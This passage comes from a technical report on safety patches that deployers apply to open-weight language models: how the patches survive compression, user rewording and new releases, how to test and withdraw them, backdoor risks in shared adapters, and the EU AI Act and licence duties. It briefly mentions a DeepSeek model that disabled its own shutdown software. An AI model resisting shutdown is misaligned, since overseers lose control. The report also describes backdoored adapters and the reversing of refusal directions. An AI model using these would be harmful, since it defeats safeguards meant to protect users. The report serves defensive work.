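| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
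| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also train the model on examples during compression, so part of the damage may come from that training. AWQ doesn't, so its results are the best evidence that rounding alone can weaken refusals.

Q-resafe repairs the model after compression. For each prompt, the original model writes the preferred answer and the compressed model writes the rejected one, and DPO then trains a correction to the compressed weights. To limit side effects, Q-resafe updates only the weights that matter most for safety. It estimates each weight's importance as

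importance = |weight × gradient|

which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Updating the top 60% of weights gave an attack success rate of 1.8%, nearly as good as the 1.6% from updating them all, and took 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 2.1. Updating the top 20% left the rate at 13.9%. In this model, then, restoring safety took a change to a large share of the weights.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues tried a version without training, which keeps the important weights at 16 bits and compresses the rest to 4. With one way of sampling answers, AWQ had raised the attack success rate from 25.1% to 42.4%, and this version brought it back to 25.0%. But with their default of 60% of weights at 16 bits, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose more than half of the memory saving.

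Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, repair a fine-tuned model during compression instead. They first train a simple linear classifier for each layer of the released model, which learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations. Then they choose the rounding settings for the fine-tuned model. For harmless prompts, the settings should keep each layer's output as close as possible to what it was before compression. For harmful prompts, they should minimise

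log(1 + exp(−s))

where s is the classifier's score, which is higher the more clearly the activation looks harmful. The loss is 0.69 when s = 0 and 0.05 when s = 3, so the settings push harmful prompts away from the boundary, where the model can recognise them again.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on everyday instructions, in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful, and compressed it to 8 bits. Averaged over five training mixtures, repairing the model cut the share of harmful answers from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. In single tests, the share of harmful answers fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters.

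These results are good for a deployer that has to compress a damaged model, but they don't show whether an earlier patch survives compression. Q-resafe starts from released models, and Q-realign starts from fine-tuned models that no one had yet repaired. A merged patch made of small changes seems particularly at risk, given what happened to RMCT at 16 bits.

Q-resafe could perhaps carry a patch through compression. Its preferred answers come from the model before compression, so if a deployer used the patched full-precision model to generate them, the compressed model would learn to imitate the patched behaviour. Q-realign is less suitable for an inherited flaw, because its classifiers come from the released model, which may not represent the flaw as harmful. A deployer could also keep the patch as a separate 16-bit adapter on top of the compressed model. That would protect the adapter from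 rounding, but compression would still change its inputs, so the combination would need testing.

### Users who look for a way around

A user can't remove a patch from a deployer's server but can keep rewording a request. Tests with a fixed list of prompts say little about this. Suppose a patched model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and a user tries 50 different wordings. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one works would be

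1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that firmly refuses one wording will often refuse similar ones. But an attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the odds that a later attempt succeeds.

Patches tend to do worse when researchers test them against such attackers. Models repaired with NeWTral, the adapter translator by Arazzi and colleagues, complied more than twice as often when an automated attacker rewrote its prompts.

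For other patches, including the Safety Direction Adapter and the one-example repair, the developers' tests used only fixed lists of prompts. Those results are weak evidence of how well the patches would withstand a determined user.

A patch can fail even without an attacker if ordinary prompts differ from its training data. Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. They then moved the hint elsewhere in the prompt and measured how much of the original problem each repair removed.

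| Model | Repair | Hint before the question | Hint at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BCT | 95% | 18% |
| | ACT | 92% | 9% |
| | AttCT | 91% | 3% |
| | RMCT | 92% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BCT | 72% | −21% |
| | ACT | 93% | 7% |
| | AttCT | 92% | 5% |
| | RMCT | 97% | 62% |

Most of the repairs lost almost all their effect when the hint came last, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow hints than it was at release. RMCT on Llama was the exception. RMCT's 38% on Gemma overstates the repaired model's resistance to hints, because the model tended to answer D and so appeared to resist hints towards other letters.

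More varied training data helped, but with a tradeoff on Llama. When Gupta and colleagues spread the training hints over four positions, BCT removed 93% of the problem at the end of the prompt on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But on Llama, its effect on hints before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Meta-SecAlign had more success with the same idea, varying where injected instructions appeared.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tested whether repaired models still avoid harm when the opening of a harmful answer is already written for them. This matters because a model may have learned little more than to begin with a refusal. The paper reports that its repair made fine-tuned models as safe, or nearly as safe, as the originals.

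Test results under attack also depend on reliable scoring. The automatic judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested did only slightly better than chance on answers produced under attack, so deployers should have people read a sample of the answers before trusting automatic scores.

### When a new release arrives

Arif and colleagues meant their prefix to last only until the next major release. If the new release still has the flaw, a deployer might hope to reuse the old patch.

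A LoRA adapter will load on a new model only if the weight matrices have the same shapes as the old model's, and even then it may do nothing useful. The adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where A and B are the adapter's trained matrices and x is the layer's input, so its effect depends on how the model represents a prompt in x. Suppose the old model represented harmful prompts as (1, 0), and the adapter responds only to the first number. If the new model represents them as (0, 1), the adapter adds nothing for harmful prompts and may respond to unrelated ones. Refusal directions and safety vectors have the same weakness.

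How well a patch carries over to a new release probably depends on how the developer made that release. TRACE, SafetyLock and the Safety Direction Adapter all worked on several derivatives of the model they were made for, so a patch has some chance of working if the developer only trained the old version further. But in one TRACE experiment, an adapter trained only on the original weights restored little safety once fine-tuning had changed them. If the developer trained the new release from scratch, there is little reason to expect the old patch to work at all.

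The developer may not say which of these it did. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use the weights to judge whether two models were trained independently. A deployer could run one before deciding whether to try the old patch.

When a new model release needs a new patch, a deployer can reuse its prompts, automatic judge and safety tests. It can also reuse answers from a separate teacher model, but methods such as BCT and Meta-SecAlign train a model on its own answers, so they need fresh ones from the new release. Training the patch can take less than two hours for a small model.

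Before doing any of this, the deployer should test the new release without a patch. The developer may have fixed the flaw, and the Gemma models in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* became less safe when given a repair they didn't need.

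## How does a deployer set, test and withdraw a patch?

A deployer should first reproduce the flaw and measure the unpatched model. It can then choose a method, set the patch's strength on prompts kept out of the final test, and retest. It should release the patch in a removable form and test again whenever the model changes. In two case studies by Seth and colleagues, a patch at full strength ruined a medical model, and a general safety test nearly missed a serious flaw in a lending model.

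### Reproduce the flaw and record a baseline

The deployer should test the model with the same system prompt, adapters, compression and sampling settings that users will get, because any of these can change how often the flaw appears. The deployer should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests and how well it performs its normal tasks. If the deployer has fine-tuned the model, running the same tests on the original release will show whether the flaw existed before fine-tuning.

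The lending case shows why the baseline has to include a test of the specific flaw. At each stage, Seth and colleagues measured how often their loan model refused general harmful requests and how often it refused prompts that pushed it to lend unfairly.

| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Unfair-lending prompts refused | Answers citing protected attributes | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
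| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After weight repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After weight repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

A deployer that ran only the general test would have seen refusals fall by four points and might have released the fine-tuned model. The general test is just as misleading after the repair, because the final model refused more general harmful requests than the original but still cited attributes such as sex or religion in five of six answers.

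The original model was already weak on unfair lending, so matching it isn't enough. A lender would have to set its own target based on what the law and its customers require.

The test also appears to have used only 24 prompts, since every rate in the two lending columns fits a set of that size. If so, 8.3% is two refusals, and the fall to zero is weak evidence of drift, because a model that refuses 8.3% of such prompts has a 12% chance of refusing none of 24. The rise from 16 to 23 answers citing protected attributes is harder to attribute to chance.

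The same reasoning shows how many prompts a deployer needs. If a model fails with probability p on each prompt, it passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes all 24 prompts could still have a failure rate as high as about 12%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to pass all of about 300 prompts.

Inspecting the model's activations can't replace these tests. Han and Takahashi compared each derivative's refusal direction with that of the model it came from. In two Qwen derivatives the direction had hardly moved, but their average scores across safety, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability were 10 and 14 points below the original's. Publishers' safety notes on their models were also a poor guide.

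### Choose a method by what is available

Seth and colleagues suggest first considering what the deployer can access. A deployer that controls the fine-tuning can repeat it with safeguards. If the deployer can't edit the weights, it can use steering and filters. If it can edit them and has suitable reference models, they recommend trying weight arithmetic first, because it takes less than a minute. If that doesn't work well enough, the deployer can try SafeLoRA or unlearning.

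This order is based on access and cost, and Seth and colleagues don't present it as a prediction of which method will work best. It also assumes that the problem is safety drift rather than an inherited flaw.

With weight arithmetic, a deployer can change the whole model or only certain layers, neurons or circuits. A narrower edit should disturb the model less, but it depends more on finding the right place. In the lending case, the diagnosis pointed mainly to the later layers. Strong steering there badly damaged the model's usefulness, while gentler steering in the early layers increased refusals of unfair-lending prompts without lowering decision quality. A deployer can therefore use such a diagnosis to choose where to try first, but still has to compare the results.

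### Set the strength

In the medical case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its accuracy on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical test, fell by only about two points.

They then tried task arithmetic, which adds a safety vector to the model's weights. At full strength, it cut refusals to 13.5% and clinical accuracy to 20.7%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Garbled text doesn't count as a refusal, which would explain why adding too much of the safety vector also lowered the refusal rate.

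At a strength of 0.2, the same method raised HarmBench refusals to 72.0% and left clinical accuracy at 50.0%. The table compares it with two other methods, each at its own tuned setting.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA accuracy | Time to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| After medical fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
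| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMERGE, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMERGE did best, recovering about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench and nearly three quarters on AdvBench with no loss of clinical accuracy. RESTA was worse than no patch on both AdvBench and MedMCQA, even after tuning. SafeMERGE's setting is a threshold that determines which layers to change, so "strength" can mean different things for different methods.

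These figures don't measure over-refusal, which matters a great deal in a medical model. Doctors and nurses have good reasons to ask about overdoses and controlled drugs, and a patch that scores very well on HarmBench might stop the model from answering such questions.

A sensible procedure is to start with a weak patch and strengthen it until the model meets the target for the flaw. If over-refusal or lost accuracy exceeds a limit set beforehand, the deployer should try another method. Weight arithmetic produces each version in seconds, so most of the time goes into testing.

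Han and Takahashi instead start at λ = 1 and reduce the strength only if the model's answers to a small set of prompts collapse. This gives them one setting for a whole family of derivatives, but collapse is a loose limit on strength, because a model can refuse far too many harmless requests while still writing good sentences. They acknowledge that tuning the patch for each derivative would probably improve some results. A deployer with one model to repair has little reason to skip that tuning.

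The deployer should choose the patch's strength using different prompts from those in the final test. Suppose ten strengths all have a true refusal rate of 70%, and the deployer tests each on a separate set of 200 prompts. The best of the ten will typically score about 75% by chance alone, so the deployer would choose it and overestimate its refusal rate by about five points. Using the same 200 prompts for every strength would reduce this error but not eliminate it.

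The simplest solution is to divide the prompts into one set for making the patch, one for choosing its strength and one for the final test. Even separate test prompts can be too similar to the other two sets. Han and Takahashi point out that their test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts that defined the patch, so their results don't show how well the patch works on prompts from other sources. A deployer can make its final test harder by adding reworded prompts, prompts in other languages and requests from its own users.

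### Retest the patched model

The deployer should now repeat every baseline test on the patched model and report over-refusal separately from refusals of harmful requests. Seth and colleagues' library separates the two kinds of refusal using OR-Bench, which has harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. The library leaves refusals of the harmless prompts out of the safety average, so a model can't raise its score by refusing them.

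A simple program can catch some broken answers. Han and Takahashi searched for text with almost no spaces and for very long unbroken strings. On the derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, this check flagged 4.21% of answers with their adapter and 3.83% without it, so most of the flags came from problems that existed before the patch or from errors in the detector.

People should also read some of the answers, because automatic judges often disagree and some apparent changes aren't real. In one Llama derivative, the majority verdict on an answer changed from refusal to acceptance after the patch, although the new answer still began by declining to give advice. In a Qwen derivative, the verdict changed from acceptance to refusal, but both answers began by confirming that malware authors could do what the user had asked about.

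Han and Takahashi say a deployer should measure the model with and without the patch before deciding whether to release it for high-stakes uses. They would accept an untested patch for low-stakes uses, or as a temporary measure until the deployer can run an audit. Using an untested patch temporarily is questionable, because their own adapter made some derivatives worse overall. A filter or an extra instruction is often a better temporary measure, since it leaves the model unchanged.

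### Risks in the patch file

A deployer that downloads a patch has to consider who made it. An adapter from an unknown publisher may work as described and also contain hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Ordinary tests can miss this behaviour. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters with hidden behaviour that still scored about 95% on their normal task.

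A deployer can screen adapters for backdoors by examining their weights, without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics for each adapter and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier labelled every test adapter correctly in three model families.

Lelle's results suggest that such classifiers may not carry over to other models. A weight statistic that separated good and bad adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.65 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on a 7-billion version. A behavioural test, which runs the adapter on varied inputs and checks its answers for unusual changes, carried over without adjustment. Both teams made their own harmful adapters, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety when a publisher has designed an adapter to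 avoid detection. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes detecting hidden behaviour in merged adapters as an open problem.

Provenance checks address a different risk, that someone has replaced or altered the file. The software-security nonprofit OWASP warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that a model's published description doesn't guarantee where the model came from. It recommends digital signatures, file hashes and a signed inventory of components. A hash, or digest, is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

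The software company Red Hat (2026) recommends storing adapters in a private registry and identifying each by its digest, because a label such as "latest" can later refer to a different file. It also advises keeping a signed record of who trained the adapter, on which base model and with what data.

These checks can confirm that a file is the one its publisher made, but not that the publisher was honest or careful. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, also found that a shared steering vector can be harmful even when a user has verified how its publisher calculated it. Many directions and small adapters take only minutes to make, so a deployer can often avoid the problem by making its own from data it has checked.

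Publishing a patch creates a risk for others, because someone can reverse a refusal direction to weaken a model's refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their adapters in stages, which gives reviewers time to find problems before the files spread.

Withholding the patch file gives limited protection when the model is public, because anyone with the weights can calculate a similar direction. It mainly hinders people who lack the skill or hardware to do that, but it also hinders defenders who would have used the patch properly.

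### Release the patch with a way back

Before release, the deployer should save a version record with the digests of the model and the patch, the method, the strength, the layers it changes, the serving settings and the test results. Seth and colleagues' library can package a repaired model as a numbered version, block its release until it meets preset safety thresholds, and return to an earlier version.

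The deployer can then release the patch in stages, first in a test environment and then for a small share of requests. If refusals of ordinary requests rise sharply, only some users will be affected. A staged release is easiest with a LoRA adapter that hasn't been merged into the weights.

The server should load only approved adapters. vLLM can load new adapters while it is running, but its documentation warns against doing this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Red Hat advises loading approved adapters when the server starts and restricting who can send it commands.

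How easily a deployer can withdraw a patch depends on its form. A learned prefix or a steering vector has no effect once the software stops applying it. For separate adapters, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes one command that disables all attached adapters and another that re-enables them.

A patch merged into the weights is harder to remove, because subtracting it may not restore the original values. In bf16, for example, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1 because of rounding. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996. The deployer should therefore keep the original file and use it to withdraw the patch.

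Withdrawing the patch brings back the flaw, so the deployer needs a tested fallback, such as the previous patch, a filter or temporarily turning off the affected feature. For the DeepSeek model that disabled its shutdown software, the fallback could be the explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

### Test again after every change

Further fine-tuning, merging, compression, a second adapter or a new upstream release can weaken a patch, so the deployer should test the patch again after each of these changes. The deployer should also retest after adding any new steering vector, even one meant only to change the model's style.

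Smaller changes are easier to overlook. A new system prompt, different sampling settings or an update to the serving software can alter the model's answers without changing its weights. If the version record covers all these components, a program can compare it with the running system and flag any difference for testing. The deployer could run a short test of the original flaw after every small change and the full set of tests before each release.

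The deployer should also replace some of the test prompts from time to time. If it adjusts the patch after each failed test and reruns the same prompts, the patch will gradually fit those prompts, and a pass will be weaker evidence of how the model treats new requests.

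## Are these patches a third category between wrappers and upstream fixes?

Deployer patches are a useful third category for deciding who maintains a repair and is responsible for it. They vary too much to be a good technical category, ranging from steering vectors that a deployer can switch off at once to merged weight edits that produce a new model. Neither EU law nor the common open-weight licences treat them as a separate category.

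### Seven tests

| Test | Wrapper | Steering, learned prefix or separate adapter | Merged weight edit | Upstream fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Text entering or leaving the model | Activations, learned inputs or detachable weights | The deployer's model file | The developer's model file |
| Who can make it? | Anyone who uses the model, including API customers | Anyone with the weights and suitable serving software | Anyone with the weights | The upstream developer |
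| Does the model file behave more safely on its own? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a request get round it? | Yes, through disguised wording or a server that doesn't apply it | Yes, in the same two ways | Only through disguised wording | Only through disguised wording |
| How does a deployer remove it? | Switch it off | Switch it off | Restore the original file | Return to the earlier release |
| Do other copies benefit? | Only if the deployer shares it | Only if the deployer shares it | Only if the deployer shares it | Yes, once their operators install it |
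| Who answers for the repair? | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | The developer |

Running the model file alone shows whether a repair changed the model's own tendencies. If someone copies the file to another machine and the flaw comes back, the repair was in the software that ran the model.

When a patch is merged into the weights, every server with that file runs the patched model. A filter works only on servers where someone has installed it. Merging doesn't help against disguised requests, however.

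### The case for a separate category

Deployer patches are a third category. They act inside the model, as upstream fixes do, but the deployer makes them rather than the developer. The deployer also makes wrappers, but those act outside the model.

A patch acts inside the model, so it can change how the model reaches its answer. A lender could filter out answers that mention an applicant's sex, but the model might still base its decision on sex and give another reason. A patch could in principle change the decision itself, although the repairs Seth and colleagues tried on their lending model achieved little.

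Ownership matters because a deployer will probably have to remake its patch for each new model release, whereas the developer does that work for an upstream fix. A text filter can usually stay in place.

A deployer can patch a model without the developer's agreement or knowledge. This lets the deployer act quickly, but every other copy of the model keeps the flaw, and several deployers may each repair it separately.

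### The case against

Seth and colleagues instead divide the methods by what their software library returns. Weight arithmetic, retraining and unlearning each return a checkpoint, meaning a saved model file. Steering returns a "wrapped model" rather than a checkpoint, and they consider it an answer to a different deployment question. On this view there is no third category, because steering is a wrapper and a repair merged into the weights is a new derivative.

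Other researchers draw the line in much the same place. Arif and colleagues describe their learned prefix as external to the model's weights and architecture. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists activation steering, prompting and tool use as techniques that don't directly modify the model. It counts fine-tuning, unlearning and compression as alterations to the model.

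This line depends more on how a deployer stores the repair than on what the repair does. SafetyLock has the same effect whether a deployer applies it at run time or stores it in the model file, but only the stored version would count as a repaired model. A LoRA adapter crosses the same line when a deployer merges it into the model's weights. The distinction is useful for deciding how to version, move and withdraw a repair, but it doesn't predict the repair's side effects.

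Safety drift, in which a deployer's fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, raises a different objection. The deployer is the developer of the resulting derivative, so repairing that derivative is an upstream fix. Seth and colleagues note that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. The original model's developer may have nothing to correct. A deployer's patch substitutes for someone else's fix only when the flaw was already in the released model.

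Even then, the label depends on one's place in the supply chain. Microsoft's retrained version of DeepSeek R1 is a downstream repair of DeepSeek's model, but for a company that downloads that version, Microsoft is the upstream developer. Casper and colleagues warn that when models are modified and redistributed many times, it becomes harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

The category therefore can't be defined by technique. Meta used the same method to make adapters against prompt injection for its own Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Only the Qwen adapters are an outsider's repair, because Meta develops Llama itself. A workable definition of the third category is a change inside a model that someone other than its developer makes and has to maintain.

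### Compensating controls and virtual patches

Information security already has terms for protection that doesn't depend on the vendor. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *compensating controls* as controls that an organisation uses in place of those in a standard baseline and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". Its older definition of *compensating security control* explicitly includes management and operational measures as well as technical ones.

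These definitions depend on what a control replaces and how well it protects, not on which part of the system it changes. Suppose a baseline requires an organisation to install the vendor's fix for a known flaw, but the vendor hasn't made one. A filter, a human reviewer or a deployer patch could each serve as a compensating control if it protected the system about as well as the fix would. That condition is demanding, and Microsoft's version of R1 would be hard to count as a compensating control without the filters Microsoft recommends.

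A virtual patch is a narrower idea, which OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* defines as a layer that prevents and reports attempts to exploit a known vulnerability. The layer intercepts an attack before it reaches the application and leaves the application's source code unchanged. Despite its name, a virtual patch is equivalent to an input filter, which is a wrapper. Steering differs because the model still receives the harmful request but processes it differently.

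Steering is closer to live patching, in which an administrator redirects calls from faulty functions in a running Linux kernel to corrected ones. The repair acts inside the program, but it disappears if the machine restarts from the original kernel file without reloading the patch.

Security guidance doesn't always separate a patch from a mitigation. NIST's *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems* treats isolation and other mitigations as alternatives to patching, whereas the Missouri Office of Administration's *Enterprise Patch Management* uses "mitigate" both for eliminating a vulnerability and for adding controls around it. The broader usage suits language models better. A software patch can remove the faulty code that an attack needs, but a model patch, like most upstream fixes to models, usually makes a failure rarer without ruling it out.

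### How far the comparison with Linux distributions holds

A Linux distribution such as Debian packages software that other people write. If the developers haven't fixed a bug, the distribution can ship the program with its own patch, then drop the patch once the developers release a fix. Debian keeps these patches as separate files, with a standard header for recording where each one came from and whether anyone has sent it upstream. A deployer that repairs an inherited flaw is in a similar position and could keep similar records.

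Model patches can't be reviewed the way software patches can. A programmer can work out what a software patch does by reading the lines it removes and adds. Even a small LoRA adapter, though, can contain over 100,000 numbers for a single weight matrix, and no reviewer can judge any of them separately. Reviewers can check the training data and test the model's behaviour, but they can't tell from reading the adapter how the model will treat an untested prompt.

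Reviewers can miss errors in readable patches too. In 2006, a Debian maintainer removed code from OpenSSL, a cryptography library, to silence warnings from a debugging tool. After the change, the library generated guessable encryption keys, and Debian didn't announce the problem until 2008. But Debian could then identify the faulty change, restore the missing code and tell users which keys to replace. A deployer that finds a fault in a weight patch has no equivalent code to restore, so it has to weaken the patch, withdraw it or train another.

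Conflicts between patches are also harder to notice. If two software patches change the same lines, the tools normally report a conflict, but two weight patches of the same shape add together without an error even if they undo each other's effects. A deployer may discover the conflict only by testing the combined model.

A developer is also unlikely to copy a deployer's weight changes into its next release, because all the weights may be different. The developer could still use the failing prompts, the better answers and the safety tests, which don't depend on one version of the model. Sending this data is the closest a deployer can come to sending a patch upstream.

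### When a patch makes the deployer a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has legal duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when changing someone else's model makes the modifier a provider. The European Commission (2025) considers this to happen only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its indicative criterion is the amount of computation used for training:

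C(modification) > C(original) / 3

For many language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If a deployer trains all the weights, P is the same for the original training and the patch, so it cancels out. The deployer then crosses the threshold only if its patch uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training.

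Almost no safety patch would come close to the one-third threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, a third of which is 12 trillion. A patch trained for ten passes on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 5 million tokens, 2.4 million times fewer.

If the deployer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for others. Even Microsoft's repair of R1 would probably fall below the lower threshold. If its 460,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens and Microsoft used each once, the formula gives about 9 × 10^21 operations, below the 3.3 × 10^22 threshold. This estimate is too high, because R1 uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

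How to count weight arithmetic is less clear. The Commission's general instructions for estimating a model's cumulative training computation include the computation used to produce any weights combined to make it. Applied literally to a safety vector, this could include the reference model's original training and put a patch that takes three seconds above the threshold. The guidelines don't address this case, but it would be more sensible to count only the training that made the safe and unsafe versions differ, since the subtraction cancels what they share.

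Keeping a patched model in-house doesn't necessarily avoid these rules. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a service to others or affects people's rights. However, a deployer whose changes fall below the modification threshold normally doesn't become the model's provider.

A deployer that did cross the threshold would have to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the deployer would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

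If the original developer changes a model's weights, or someone does so on its behalf, the Commission regards the result as the same model. The legal status of a weight change can therefore depend on who made it, which supports defining deployer patches by ownership.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers three weeks later, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

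### Computation is a poor measure of changes in safety

Training on a hundred harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and training on a single example can sometimes restore them. Both changes use far less computation than the threshold. The Commission's underlying test could still apply to such changes, since it includes a significant change in systemic risk.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour directly. They would score the original and altered models on several broad capabilities and add up the differences:

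d = Σ |C(original, i) − C(altered, i)|

where C is the score on capability i. An altered model would count as new if d exceeded a limit, which they leave to policymakers.

This measure would also miss many safety patches. A good patch changes how often the model gives harmful answers without changing its capabilities, so d would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work.

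### Patches to high-risk systems

Different rules apply when a model is part of a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation research centre CERRE, explains that a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the initial assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

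This test doesn't depend on computation or on whether the change reaches the weights. CERRE proposes that official guidance should consider changes to system prompts, filters and safety thresholds, as well as fine-tuning and unlearning. A wrapper could therefore be a substantial modification. In one of CERRE's examples, a company lowers the score that applicants need to reach a shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

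A patch isn't exempt just because its purpose is safety. Steering a recruitment model away from mentioning sex could also change its accuracy for different groups of applicants. Under general EU product guidance, software repairs count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, and unaffected features don't need new tests. But side effects are hard to predict, so a deployer would struggle to show which features its patch left unchanged.

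Providers can reduce this problem by planning for patches. If the initial assessment covers the kinds of patch the provider may apply and sets limits on their effects, a later patch within those limits shouldn't count as substantial.

Even a planned change can affect other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where the provider of a surgical-risk model recalibrates it as planned. A separate system that monitors patients after surgery relies on the risk scores, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A deployer should therefore retest any system that uses the patched model's output.

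Companies still have some time to prepare. The EU AI Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### What open-weight licences require

Permissive licences require little of a deployer that patches a model. DeepSeek's MIT licence allows any change, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also requires a deployer that distributes changed files to mark them as changed. Neither licence requires the deployer to publish its patch or tell the developer about it.

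Meta's licences are stricter. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, a company that distributes a patched Llama, or offers a product or service containing one, must display "Built with Llama". If the company used Llama to train or improve a model it makes available, that model's name must also begin with "Llama".

The naming rule also covers models improved with Llama's outputs. If a deployer patched a Qwen model using answers from a Llama 3.1 teacher and then released it, the patched model's name would have to start with "Llama".

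The older Llama 2 licence goes further and forbids using the model's outputs to improve language models outside the Llama 2 family. This could affect the one-example repair by Zhang and colleagues, because Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusal in the training example. A deployer that wants to apply the repair to a Qwen or Mistral model should either check the licence first or write its own refusal.

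The choice of licence can also affect a deployer's duties under the AI Act. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission doesn't count a licence as free and open-source if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users. The Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so a deployer that republished a patched Llama under the same terms probably couldn't claim the exemption.
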